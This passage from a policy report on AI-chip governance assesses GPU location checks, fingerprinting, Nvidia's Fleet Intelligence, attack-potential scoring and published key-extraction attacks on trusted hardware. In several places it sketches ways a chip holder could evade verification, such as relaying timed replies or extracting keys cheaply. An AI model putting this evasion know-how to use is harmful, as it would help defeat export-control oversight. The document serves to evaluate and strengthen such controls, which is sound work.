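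In the RAND version that Ansari describes, a chip without a licence slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping. This could let a lawful holder save work and diagnose the fault, but not keep a service running. A smuggler with 100 such chips would still have the equivalent of one chip at normal performance.

A laboratory could test much of O.Serve by interrupting the supply of licences, measuring how soon the chip resumes after a valid one arrives, and counting false stops over long runs at different temperatures and voltages. It couldn't test whether the authority will answer in time or still have its keys in five years. Keeping the keys in certified hardware security modules, which store keys and sign with them, would be some evidence that the authority will still have them. For the rest, a holder would want a contract or law that binds the authority to P.Service and requires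 compensation when licences arrive late.

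## Measurements of location checks on GPUs

The draft location profile assumes that each landmark is where the verifier thinks it is, that an honest chip can reply fast enough to give a useful distance, and that the reply comes from the right chip. Researchers have tested parts of this on real GPUs, but nobody in these trials tried to cheat, so the results are a best case.

### Finding rented GPUs

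For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented five GPUs and checked the providers' claims about them without Nvidia's keys or special access. To check the locations, they timed messages over the internet and converted the times into distances using the speed of signals in optical fibre.

In one run, the rented machine exchanged messages with 30 of 48 public landmarks. The tightest result put it within 3,168 km of one of them. Alpay and Alpay then checked whether decoys, which are cities where the machine was not, lay within the permitted distance of every landmark. They report rejecting 9 of 11 decoys, but their results name only ten, including Reykjavik, which they wrongly accepted. The claimed site, Sofia, also passed, so they used other evidence to choose between the two cities, including that the machine's network belonged to a Bulgarian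 operator. The rented machine did the timing itself in this run, so a dishonest provider could have changed the figures.

For a machine with an Nvidia B200, Alpay and Alpay reversed the direction of measurement, using 169 probes around the world from the public RIPE Atlas network to time connections to the machine. One probe reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, but its registered location was so far away that the signal would have had to travel faster than light. They attributed this to an error in the registered location and excluded the reading by looking for the position that agreed with the most readings. The other 168 probes placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoys. A similar run with 167 probes placed an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site and also ruled out all 11 decoys.

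The nearest probe to the B200 measured a round trip of 0.79 ms, which at fibre speed allows any position within 79 km of that probe, so a verifier should not treat 44 km as the greatest distance a holder could hide. The next table shows the tightest limit from each run at fibre speed and at the speed of light in a vacuum. The last column adds 1 ms for the chip to sign its reply, a step these runs did not include.

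| Run | Round trip | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Vacuum speed, with signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia machine, 30 landmarks | 31.7 ms | 3,168 km | 4,750 km | 4,900 km |
| V100, 167 probes | 2.98 ms | 298 km | 447 km | 597 km |
| B200, 168 probes | 0.79 ms | 79 km | 119 km | 269 km |

Most of the difference between the V100 and the B200 comes from how close the nearest probe happened to be.

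The misplaced probe, one of 169 landmarks, violated the draft profile's assumption without any attacker. The error was easy to spot because it was so large. A probe 50 km from its registered position would give readings that look normal, and if it were the nearest probe, it would set the limit. A verifier should therefore survey its own landmarks and have at least two near each data centre.

Nobody tried to falsify the probe results. The decoys were points on a map, and nobody moved a GPU or forwarded its traffic. Alpay and Alpay write that their method suits cooperative hosts, since a host can refuse to run the test.

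The paper also argues that its method resists relaying, where a machine in an approved place answers for a GPU somewhere else. Its certificate combines the network timings with a fingerprint of the GPU, based on how long each of its processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. But the probes timed replies from an open network port on the host, which can reply without using the GPU. The host could therefore answer the probes itself and pass the fingerprint job to a GPU in another country. A full fingerprinting sweep of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a signal in fibre to go round the world 12 times, so the extra delay from relaying would be hard to notice.

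### Telling identical GPUs apart

The fingerprint in that trial hardly changed over six hours at full load. It also separated two GPUs perfectly, but they were different products with 170 and 188 processing units, so counting the units would also have distinguished them. A verifier needs to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model.

Tee and Happel tested GPU fingerprinting on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. The GPU's processing units compete to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it depends partly on tiny manufacturing differences. The verifier sends a number, called a seed, that changes which threads take part and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so the GPU's holder can't reuse an old answer.

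Each of the 24 GPUs ran the test ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. Eight of the ten runs served as the registered record and the other two as the check. Matching a single run to the closest record identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 98.5%. At that lower bound, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 wrong results in every round of checks. Identifying one chip out of 100,000 is also harder than identifying one out of 24.

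Tee and Happel did not try to imitate a GPU, and they leave attacks by an opposing team to future work. They haven't yet established whether a fingerprint survives transport, power cycles and changes in temperature. A location check would need the fingerprint to survive all three, because a chip is fingerprinted at the factory and then shipped to a data centre.

The fingerprint is also slow. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas the distance limits above depend on single milliseconds. If a holder finished the test 1% faster, for instance by overclocking the GPU, the 29 ms saved would hide 2,900 km of fibre. Pairing the fingerprint with a fast signed reply wouldn't solve this, because a holder who had extracted the key could send the signed reply from Singapore and the fingerprint from the real GPU elsewhere. For now, the fingerprint is better suited to an inspector next to the machine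 who wants to check that it is the registered one.

### Timed replies from an H100

The closest thing to a trial of the full protocol is a 2025 demonstration on an Nvidia H100. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a small team of generalist software engineers built it in a few weeks from publicly available software. It used the H100's confidential computing features, which isolate a job from the rest of the server and let the chip prove its identity. Transformer reported that the landmarks ran on Google's cloud, which suggests that a verifier could rent them instead of building the 100 to 500 servers that IAPS had estimated.

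This shows that an existing chip can take part in a timed check without new hardware, but it provides little evidence about accuracy. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the median accuracy of ping-based methods at about 60 miles (97 km) and calls this good enough for almost perfect country-level results. But that figure is for the method in general, not the H100, and half the errors are larger than 97 km. None of the published accounts gives a number of trials or describes an attempt to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary" but still rate the method's effectiveness as high, the same as on-site inspections, which seems generous when nobody has reported trying to evade it.

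### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and that it had shown this privately (the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*). An Nvidia official said the software would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services do, according to a Reuters report carried by The American Bazaar. Nvidia presented the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an "opt-in", "customer-installed" tool for managing data centres, and stressed that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware.

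The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent collects readings on power, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and the links between GPUs, along with details of drivers and firmware. It can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it sends.

A separate function, attestation, checks the GPU's integrity once a day or on demand. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration with its own key, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. Nvidia supports the agent on Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell (which includes the B200) and Vera Rubin chips, but supports attestation only on the last two. On an H100, a verifier using Fleet Intelligence would have to rely on readings that the chip has not signed,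 although the 2025 demonstration shows that the H100 can identify itself.

That is much weaker evidence, because the agent runs on the holder's own server. The holder could leave it off some machines or rewrite the published code to send invented readings. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they still deter large projects, which would have to falsify the location of thousands of chips. This argument works for checks that depend on a separate key in each chip, because the holder has to extract the key from every chip it wants to hide before it can forge the signed replies. But the holder can alter the agent once and copy it to ten thousand servers with almost no extra effort, so the argument doesn't work for the agent.

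The signed part of Fleet Intelligence covers only the chip's identity and configuration, so the draft profile would also need the GPU to sign its timed replies. The signing key may not stay secret, because, as Tee and Happel point out, Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is becoming compulsory for some customers. Nvidia had already made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*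 (Martin, 2026) reports the same requirement. The requirement doesn't cover every foreign cloud customer, and it would miss a smuggler who buys through a shell company that isn't a cloud provider. Nvidia says the tool covers over 100,000 data centre GPUs, and the company will keep sending people to customers' sites to check that products are still there.

### The argument over feasibility

Representative Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. But in July 2025, Transformer reported, the chip industry's trade bodies asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new", "untested" and "potentially infeasible".

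MIT Technology Review published Foster's account of the private talks with Nvidia on 12 November 2026. Foster recalled the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said that it never put anything in writing (Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The story therefore relies on the word of one of the bill's cosponsors, while the association represents companies that would have to comply, including Nvidia.

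The measurements are better evidence than either side's statements. They make it hard to call a basic check on a cooperative data centre "infeasible", since a few engineers built one in weeks and Nvidia now runs a related service on a large scale. It is still fair to call the check "untested" on a dishonest data centre. Foster's account doesn't settle that, because a company may be able to build a location check without knowing how hard it would be to fool. The industry's request for a review of standards is reasonable on this evidence, and a protection profile would be one way to carry it out.

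### What a profile could demand

The V100 and B200 runs would both support a limit of about 600 km, calculated at vacuum speed with 1 ms allowed for signing. A profile could put this limit in an objective for the environment if the verifier has landmarks close to the data centre. A 600 km limit would be enough to show that a chip in Singapore is not in China, but not that a chip in Gdansk is outside Kaliningrad. Two successful placements are little evidence for a rule, so a drafter should treat 600 km as a starting figure and confirm it with a pilot at several dozen sites, including some with poor connections.

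The chip's own requirement, the maximum time to sign a challenge, has less evidence behind it. The 1 ms in the table is an estimate, and none of these trials reports how long a GPU took to sign. A laboratory could measure this in an afternoon. The profile should leave the number blank until someone has measured the signing time for each generation of chip, both idle and under full load.

Requiring at least one check a day is reasonable. Nvidia already runs integrity checks that often, and a timed exchange takes only milliseconds. Even two fingerprint runs a day would take less than 0.01% of a GPU's time. The draft should keep its rule that checks come at unpredictable times. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Commerce Department periodically ask exporters or users to start the check, which would give a dishonest holder time to prepare.

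No evidence yet shows how many failed location checks should trigger an investigation. Alpay and Alpay located each machine once, and their six-hour run tested the fingerprint, not the location. To find out how often honest chips fail these checks, somebody would have to test them every day for several months, including during network faults and maintenance.

The most important missing test is one against a real opponent. An independent team would hold a set of GPUs with working keys, secretly move some of them, and try to make them all appear to be in place. The team could alter the host's software, rent private fibre and relay challenges to the moved chips. The verifier would not know which chips had moved. The test would measure the share of moved chips the verifier missed, the share of unmoved chips it wrongly flagged, and the cost of each successful deception.

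Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test of the company's verification equipment. Lucid, which develops verification tools, will fit its equipment to two servers containing 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute will design attacks, including false attestations and physical tampering, without showing Lucid the plan. One target is to detect an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location. The project is due to take 18 months, and the partners have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

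The planned design gives each server a protected identity and relies on an audit to establish the server's location, so it may not test whether someone can relay a timed reply. Lucid Computing also warns that 16 GPUs are far fewer than a frontier cluster has, and that nobody has worked out how to extend the system to 100,000 GPUs.

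## How attackers are scored, and how certified chips have fared

None of the location trials included a holder who tried to cheat. The Common Criteria include a standard estimate of how much effort cheating would take, called attack potential, which the draft profiles use wherever they require AVA_VAN.5. Evaluators assign points to an attack for the time, skill, information, samples and equipment it needs. A higher total means the attack is harder and the chip is stronger.

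For small security chips, European laboratories use ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which adapts the general Common Criteria method and was written with help from chip makers and laboratories. The points below come from the February 2025 text, but ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), a web page the agency updates, lists a final text of 16 December 2025 as the applicable version.

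### Finding an attack and repeating it

ENISA scores each attack in two phases. "Identification" is the work of inventing the attack and showing that it succeeds on a real chip. "Exploitation" is the work of repeating it on another chip, and ENISA assumes that a different person does this with step-by-step instructions from the inventor. The evaluator adds the points for both phases.

| Factor | Range of ratings | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
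|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour to over four months | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Expertise | Layman to experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public to closely guarded | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Samples needed | Fewer than 10 to more than 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment | None to several kinds of rare equipment | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Special test samples | Not needed to closely guarded | 0–9 | Not counted |

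The rating for equipment depends mainly on purchase price. Tools costing up to €10,000 are rated standard, those up to €200,000 specialised, and anything more expensive bespoke. A laboratory can save time by using special test samples, which are chips with known keys or with some protections switched off. The points for using a sample reflect how hard it would be for a real attacker to get one.

The points for knowledge reward secrecy. If the easiest attack on a chip requires design information that the maker shares only with a few teams, the chip's score rises by 6 points. Petrie and Aarne suggested that makers could publish the design of the flexHEG guarantee processor so outsiders could audit it. Under ENISA's tables, publication could lower such a chip's score from 33 to 27, and the chip would then lose the top rating. A profile for a governance feature would do better to require a high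 score without points for secrecy, since a large owner of accelerators may be able to recruit the maker's former engineers.

The total decides which attackers the chip resists:

| Points | The chip resists attackers with |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rated attack potential |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic attack potential |
| 25–30 | Moderate attack potential |
| 31 or more | High attack potential |

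A chip meets AVA_VAN.5 only if every attack that works against it scores at least 31. A laboratory may therefore know how to break a certified chip, as long as the attack reaches that score. AVA_VAN.4 is the level for moderate attack potential. A draft European standard for secure chips, iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), covers both levels.

The laboratory must consider at least the attack classes on ENISA's list, which broadly match the threats in the secure chip profile. ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and one to three for software on a chip that is already certified. An evaluator can estimate that an attack would take longer than the laboratory has, but must justify the estimate with measurements. The maker can challenge a score, and if the maker and the laboratory still disagree, the certification body decides.

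### One attack, five scores

Suppose someone invents a way to extract the identity key from an accelerator's security block. Only the factors used to score this hypothetical attack matter here.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months | 5 | Three days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Documents under a confidentiality agreement | 2 | Only the instructions | 0 |
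| Samples | 20 chips | 1 | One chip | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 16 | | 10 |

The sum is 26, so the chip would pass at AVA_VAN.4 and fail at AVA_VAN.5. Small changes to the attack greatly raise or lower the sum.

| Version of the attack | Finding | Repeating | Total | Resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 | 10 | 26 | Moderate |
| All chips share one secret | 16 | 0 | 16 | Basic |
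| Each chip takes an expert over a month | 16 | 16 | 32 | High |
| Each phase uses up more than 100 chips | 18 | 16 | 34 | High |
| The same, but the attacker already owns the chips | 15 | 10 | 25 | Moderate |

A secret shared across chips is the worst case. If the first attack reveals a master key, ENISA gives no points for repeating the attack, because the instructions can include the key. This supports the draft profiles' requirement that every accelerator have a different key.

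The last row departs from ENISA's method. ENISA adds points when an attack needs many chips because it assumes the attacker has to obtain them. That is sensible for bank cards, but the owner of a large data centre already has thousands of accelerators. If the evaluator leaves out the points for samples, the total falls from 34 to 25, and a chip that passed at AVA_VAN.5 fails.

ENISA also treats an attack as impractical, and automatically gives it the top rating, if it needs too many samples. The limit depends on how many chips the maker produces. For a line of a million chips, it would be 2,000 samples to find the attack or 500 to repeat it. A holder with 100,000 accelerators could destroy 2,500 while developing an attack and lose only 2.5% of its stock. A governance profile should therefore require evaluators to ignore the limit and give no points for samples that a large holder would already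 have. These scores would not be comparable with ordinary smart card scores, so the certificate would have to mention the change.

The scoring is also harsher on the chip because it counts the work of repeating the attack only once, so the attack scores 26 whether the holder extracts one key or 10,000. Hiding 10,000 accelerators requires extracting 10,000 keys. At three days each, that takes 30,000 days of work, or about eight years with ten workbenches. A verifier who cares mostly about large diversions would learn more if the score came with an estimate of the cost of defeating 1,000 chips. The Chip Security Act already calls for the Commerce Department to study the cost of defeating each mechanism at scale.

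How long a key stays useful also matters. ENISA points out that a week-long attack on a payment card achieves nothing if the bank cancels the card within days of its loss. The holder of an accelerator does not report it lost, so the verifier gets no such warning. An attack that takes a year could still be worthwhile if the accelerator stays valuable for several more years.

### Scores for sealed boxes

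A sealed enclosure around a server would be scored using different tables, from ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers products such as tachographs, payment terminals and hardware security modules. The top band starts at 35 points instead of 31. Skill also counts for less, and needing an expert to find an attack adds 2 points instead of 5.

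The number and type of samples count for much more. A fully working device is worth 4 points, a working device with test keys 2, and one without its final firmware 1. The evaluator multiplies these points by up to five if the attack needs several devices. The evaluator also adds points for the "window of opportunity" if the attacker has to work on the device for a long time and might be caught.

Suppose the invented attack takes 20 devices with test keys to find and one fully working device to repeat. The time, skill, information and equipment are the same as before.

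| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 |
| Samples | 10 | 4 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 12 |

The total of 34 is one point below the top band, but 14 of those points are for samples. Without them the attack scores 20, which is only enhanced-basic. The window of opportunity adds no points, because a holder can work undisturbed in its own building. If an evaluator wrongly assumed that guards might notice the attacker, the score could rise by up to 9 points and reach the top band.

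The same tool can also be rated differently in different tables. A high-end focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and rewires circuits inside a chip, is rated as bespoke equipment in the smart card tables and as specialised equipment in the tables for boxes. A profile that covers both a security block and its enclosure would have to specify which tables apply to which part.

The United States has a different system for cryptographic equipment, FIPS 140. It has four security levels and relies on lists of required features, not on points for an attacker's effort. For the physical enclosure, the levels are roughly as follows:

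- Level 1 requires ordinary production-quality components.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure and erases the keys when somebody opens a cover or door.
- Level 4 requires the device to detect penetration from any direction and erase its keys, and to protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

Level 4 is the closest existing standard for a tamper-responsive enclosure like the one Petrie and Aarne describe, although a governance profile would also require the accelerator to stop working. Very few products hold Level 4 overall. The best known are IBM's cryptographic coprocessors, cards that fit inside a server. Accelerators are much harder to cool, so these cards don't show that a maker could build an equally good enclosure around a whole tray of GPUs. Level 2 would be of little use without inspectors.

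### Laboratory attacks on attestation hardware

Current servers have protected areas called trusted execution environments, which keep a customer's work private from the server's operator. They also sign attestations, so that the customer can check from a distance that the protection is switched on. Nvidia's confidential computing, which the H100 location demonstration used, extends this protection to GPUs. Researchers have broken several of these systems since 2025:

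- WireTap and Battering RAM, both from 2025, extracted secrets from protected memory in an earlier generation of Intel servers, in Battering RAM's case with a device costing about $50.
- Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000.
- With a stolen Intel key, they also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work with no protection at all.
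- On AMD's newest server processors, the same equipment recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine.
- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root attestation secret of an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan, using software alone.

Intel and AMD had declared physical attacks out of scope. After WireTap, Intel gave the reason that its memory encryption provides "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. Intel repeats its position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia's threat model for GPUs inherits the assumptions of the Intel and AMD systems.

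The makers' position is reasonable for cloud computing. *TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that machines in closely guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because the attacker has to install a device inside the server. But guarding the data centre doesn't help when the operator is the attacker, and NIAP's assumption about secure buildings has the same problem. The physical attacks are also hard to fix, because fixing them requires changing the processor's hardware. Chuang and colleagues expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

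Cost had been the main argument for ignoring such attacks. Earlier research estimated that a similar setup cost about $170,000, and some projects that rely on the technology argued that only well-equipped laboratories could afford it. Chuang and colleagues built their setup from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

On ENISA's smart card tables, the attack scores roughly 23 points, eight short of the 31 needed for AVA_VAN.5. With standard equipment, a few samples and public information, it scores 11 points for finding and 12 for repeating. This assumes, in the maker's favour, that an expert needed more than a month to find the attack and that another expert would need up to a month to repeat it.

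Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own, without extracting a key from the GPU itself. The location draft calls this threat T.Substitute. A verifier with a register of every GPU's key could detect that the wrong chip had answered, but it could not tell which computer the right chip was in or whether the work on that computer had any protection.

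Some services have responded by checking that their hardware is in a trusted data centre before relying on its attestation. Location verification cannot use this remedy, because it needs the attestation to find out where the chip is.

The attack on EPYC Milan, by contrast, needed no physical access, so it falls within AMD's own threat model, which includes an operator with full control of the server's software. AMD gave each firmware version its own attestation key so that a flaw in an old version would not expose the keys of newer ones. With the root secret, Shen and Qin could forge valid reports for any version, so installing an update no longer proves anything about the chip. AMD had listed one of the flaws they used in a 2021 security bulletin, without technical details, and nobody had publicly shown how serious it was.

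They demonstrated the attack on one processor model and one type of motherboard, and claim only that it works on AMD's first generation of this technology. Still, a software attack is much more useful to a large holder than one that needs a workbench, because the holder can run it on thousands of servers. A verifier that discovered such an attack would probably have to stop trusting the whole generation of chips.

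These results show that a governance profile can't simply adopt the attestation hardware in current servers and add AVA_VAN.5 to the requirements. Most of them are not failures of certification, because the makers never promised physical resistance.

### Flaws in certified products

Small security chips do have certificates for high attack resistance, and researchers have broken some of those too.

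| Flaw | Published | Where it was | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | 2017 | Infineon's library for RSA keys | Only the public key |
| TPM-FAIL | 2019 | A certified STMicroelectronics security chip, and Intel firmware | Precise timing of signatures |
| Minerva | 2019 | A certified Athena smart card, and several software libraries | Precise timing of signatures |
| Titan attack | 2021 | NXP's library for elliptic-curve signatures | The device and measuring equipment |
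| EUCLEAK | 2024 | Infineon's library for elliptic-curve signatures | The device and measuring equipment |

In every case the attacker could recover a private key, which is the threat that the location and metering drafts call T.Key.

ROCA had affected chips since at least 2012 and went unnoticed for about five years. Infineon's library generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern that let anyone with a public key calculate the private one, at an estimated cost of $20,000 to $40,000 for a common key length. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the flaw. TPM-FAIL required many signatures but no expensive computing, and it recovered keys from Intel's firmware in 4 to 20 minutes.

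The longest-lasting flaw was EUCLEAK, which the security company NinjaLab reports went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level. NinjaLab's co-founder Thomas Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. It took a few minutes of measurements, with equipment worth €11,000 according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. NinjaLab considers every Infineon security microcontroller that runs the flawed library vulnerable, but did not test the attack on passports or most of the other products that contain one. It still advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because thieves are much more likely to trick someone out of a password than to borrow and open a key.

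Roche's *EUCLEAK* describes the Titan attack as an earlier case of the same kind. That attack let an attacker copy Google's Titan security key, and it affected a family of NXP chips that laboratories had last certified in 2015.

A chip may go through several evaluations as its maker revises it, and one certified chip may be part of many other certified products, so 80 evaluations do not mean 80 certificates or 80 products. Finding out which certificates a flaw affects is slow because the information is scattered through thousands of documents written for human readers. *sec-certs* (2023) presents a tool that collects Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates every week, matches them with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities, and traces which certificates refer to one another.

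The project also found that some security requirements correlate with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities in certified products. The correlation may partly reflect the type of product. An operating system is much larger than a smart card chip and attracts more researchers, so it will have more entries in a public database even if its makers are equally careful. The automatic matching can also link a vulnerability to a certificate that never covered the faulty function. For a governance feature, the references between certificates are probably more useful than the vulnerability counts, because a verifier who learned of a flaw in a library would need to know within days which accelerators contained it.

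### What the certifiers did

Germany's BSI had certified many of the Infineon products. After EUCLEAK, it issued three new certificates for Infineon trusted platform modules with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Analysis of other products was still under way at the time. BSI said makers who use certified components tell their customers about updates. Some products can be updated, while others need what BSI calls risk management.

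BSI also said that the flaw affected Infineon chips only when they were used with Infineon's cryptographic libraries, and that German government identity documents did not use the two together (heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*). This is a fair defence of the chips but a weaker one of the certificates, because many of them had also covered the library.

When NinjaLab published its findings, Infineon had already written a corrected library, but to NinjaLab's knowledge it had not yet passed an evaluation. In the meantime, buyers who needed a certificate had to choose between certified software with a known flaw and corrected software without a certificate. The tachograph and smart meter gateway profiles assume that firmware updates are certified before release, and a governance profile that copied this assumption would create the same delay. The governance profile should include an emergency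 procedure that lets the verifier accept a correction for a limited number of weeks while the laboratory examines it.

### Faulty libraries and faulty evaluations

All five flaws were in the code or calculations that make keys and signatures. They are evidence about cryptographic libraries and don't show that an attacker can easily get past the shields, sensors and encrypted memory of a certified chip. They suggest that a governance feature should do as little cryptography with secret keys as possible. The main licensing design does well here because its blocks hold no private key. Location checks and usage meters must sign, but they could use a single signature method and a small library that many outsiders have studied.

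Whether the evaluations also failed depends on how hard the attacks were. If EUCLEAK scored 31 points or more, the chips met the requirement despite the flaw. A rough calculation suggests that it scored 26, with 15 points for finding the attack and 11 for repeating it. The calculation assumes that an expert would need more than a month to find the attack and less than a day to repeat it, with specialised equipment in both phases. It also includes 2 points that might be added because Roche prepared the attack on a "sibling product", ENISA's term for the smart card he used, which had been on open sale and contained a similar chip. On these assumptions, a laboratory that had found the attack would have had to fail the chip at AVA_VAN.5.

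The laboratories also had good reason to look for this kind of leak, because extracting secrets from timing or electromagnetic signals is among the standard attacks that ENISA tells evaluators to consider. Missing ROCA was more excusable, because it was a mathematical weakness in the keys. Measuring a chip's power consumption would not have revealed it, and finding it would have required studying how the library chose its prime numbers.

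The 80 evaluations probably included far fewer than 80 independent searches for flaws. Composite evaluations reuse earlier results, so an early mistake can carry over into later certificates. The number of certificates that rely on a component is therefore weak evidence of its security unless different people have examined it from scratch. For an accelerator's signing code, a profile could require a second laboratory to repeat the cryptographic analysis without seeing the first laboratory's conclusions. It could also require the maker to give outside researchers samples and documents.

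Sibling products will be a problem for accelerators too, because makers often sell gaming and workstation cards that share parts of their design with data centre chips. If the security block is one of those parts, an attacker can practise on a cheap card from a shop, so the maker should not receive points for restricting access to data centre chips.

A profile should also assume that someone will eventually find a flaw in a certified chip. YubiKeys with older firmware kept the vulnerable library, and Yubico declined early requests from individuals for replacements. A YubiKey's owner wants it to be secure, but the holder of an accelerator might welcome the flaw and refuse the update. The verifier therefore needs the right to reject reports from old firmware after a stated date. It also needs a way to replace the identity key, because a holder who copied the old key before the update could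 keep using it. If the key comes from a secret fixed in the hardware, as on EPYC Milan, no update can replace that secret, and the verifier must rely on inspections until the holder retires the chip.

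## When a state, the manufacturer or the licensing authority is the attacker

Small teams with modest equipment found the flaws in certified chips. A government could spend far more to defeat a governance feature, and the government of the manufacturer's country might be able to change the chips before anyone else saw them.

Common Criteria protection profiles can already treat a device's holder as an attacker. The secure chip profile covers a cardholder who wants to change the balance on a payment card, and the tachograph profile covers a driver who wants to hide working hours. Governance features are harder to cover because the holder may have a state's budget and thousands of chips, and may have good reason to distrust the maker and the verifier.

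### A scale that stops at "high"

The Common Criteria evaluation methodology (2022) matches each level of vulnerability analysis with an attacker's potential. At AVA_VAN.5, the product resists attackers with "high" potential, and only an attacker with potential "beyond high" can exploit any weakness that remains. AVA_VAN.5 is the highest level, so a profile author can't require resistance to that stronger attacker by choosing a higher one.

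The top band is also very wide. In ENISA's smart card tables, it starts at 31 points and the maximum total is 76, so a chip that barely reaches it gets the same rating as one that is far harder to break. Five years of work on an attack also earns no more points than five months.

State attackers can spend years on an attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies, compares a top-priority state operation to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of published research. Over three years, those 1,000 people would put in 36,000 person-months, which is 12,000 times the three person-months that a laboratory spends testing a new chip.

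The comparison is rough, because evaluators start with the maker's documents and can estimate how long an attack would take without finishing it. But they can only do this for attacks they have thought of. FMV, the Swedish certification body, notes that evaluators typically do not recognise weaknesses that require very high attack potential to exploit.

The standard partly addresses this problem by allowing a profile's author to describe the attacker factor by factor, and to include motivation if the profile explains how to measure it. According to the methodology, its point values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies. A profile for accelerators could therefore specify an attacker with five years, experts in several fields, a failure analysis laboratory, 2,000 chips to destroy and the maker's confidential documents. An evaluation laboratory could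 rate known attacks against that description, but it could not imitate such an attacker, so the certificate should present the result as an estimate.

Petrie and Ansari have each described attackers that an author could adapt. Petrie designed the licensing blocks mainly to stop a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret $1 billion project, from unlocking large numbers of chips unnoticed. The more ambitious model is a state that attacks the chips openly. It may know unpublished weaknesses in cryptography and may have helped to design or manufacture the chips. Ansari has three tiers:

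| Attacker | Likely attacks | Standard of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-resourced non-state groups | Power analysis and voltage glitches on selected chips | Cheating costs more than complying |
| States | Circuit editing, probing, reverse engineering and hidden changes during manufacture | Inspectors can find evidence of the attack |

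Ansari expects non-state groups to attack chips selectively, while Petrie assumes a secret project working on an industrial scale. Petrie's assumption is safer for a profile author because smuggling already happens on that scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024.

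Current accelerators fall well short of resisting either of Petrie's attackers. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that makers don't typically design commercial mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. The TEE.fail researchers broke this kind of hardware for less than $1,000.

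### Breaking one chip and breaking ten thousand

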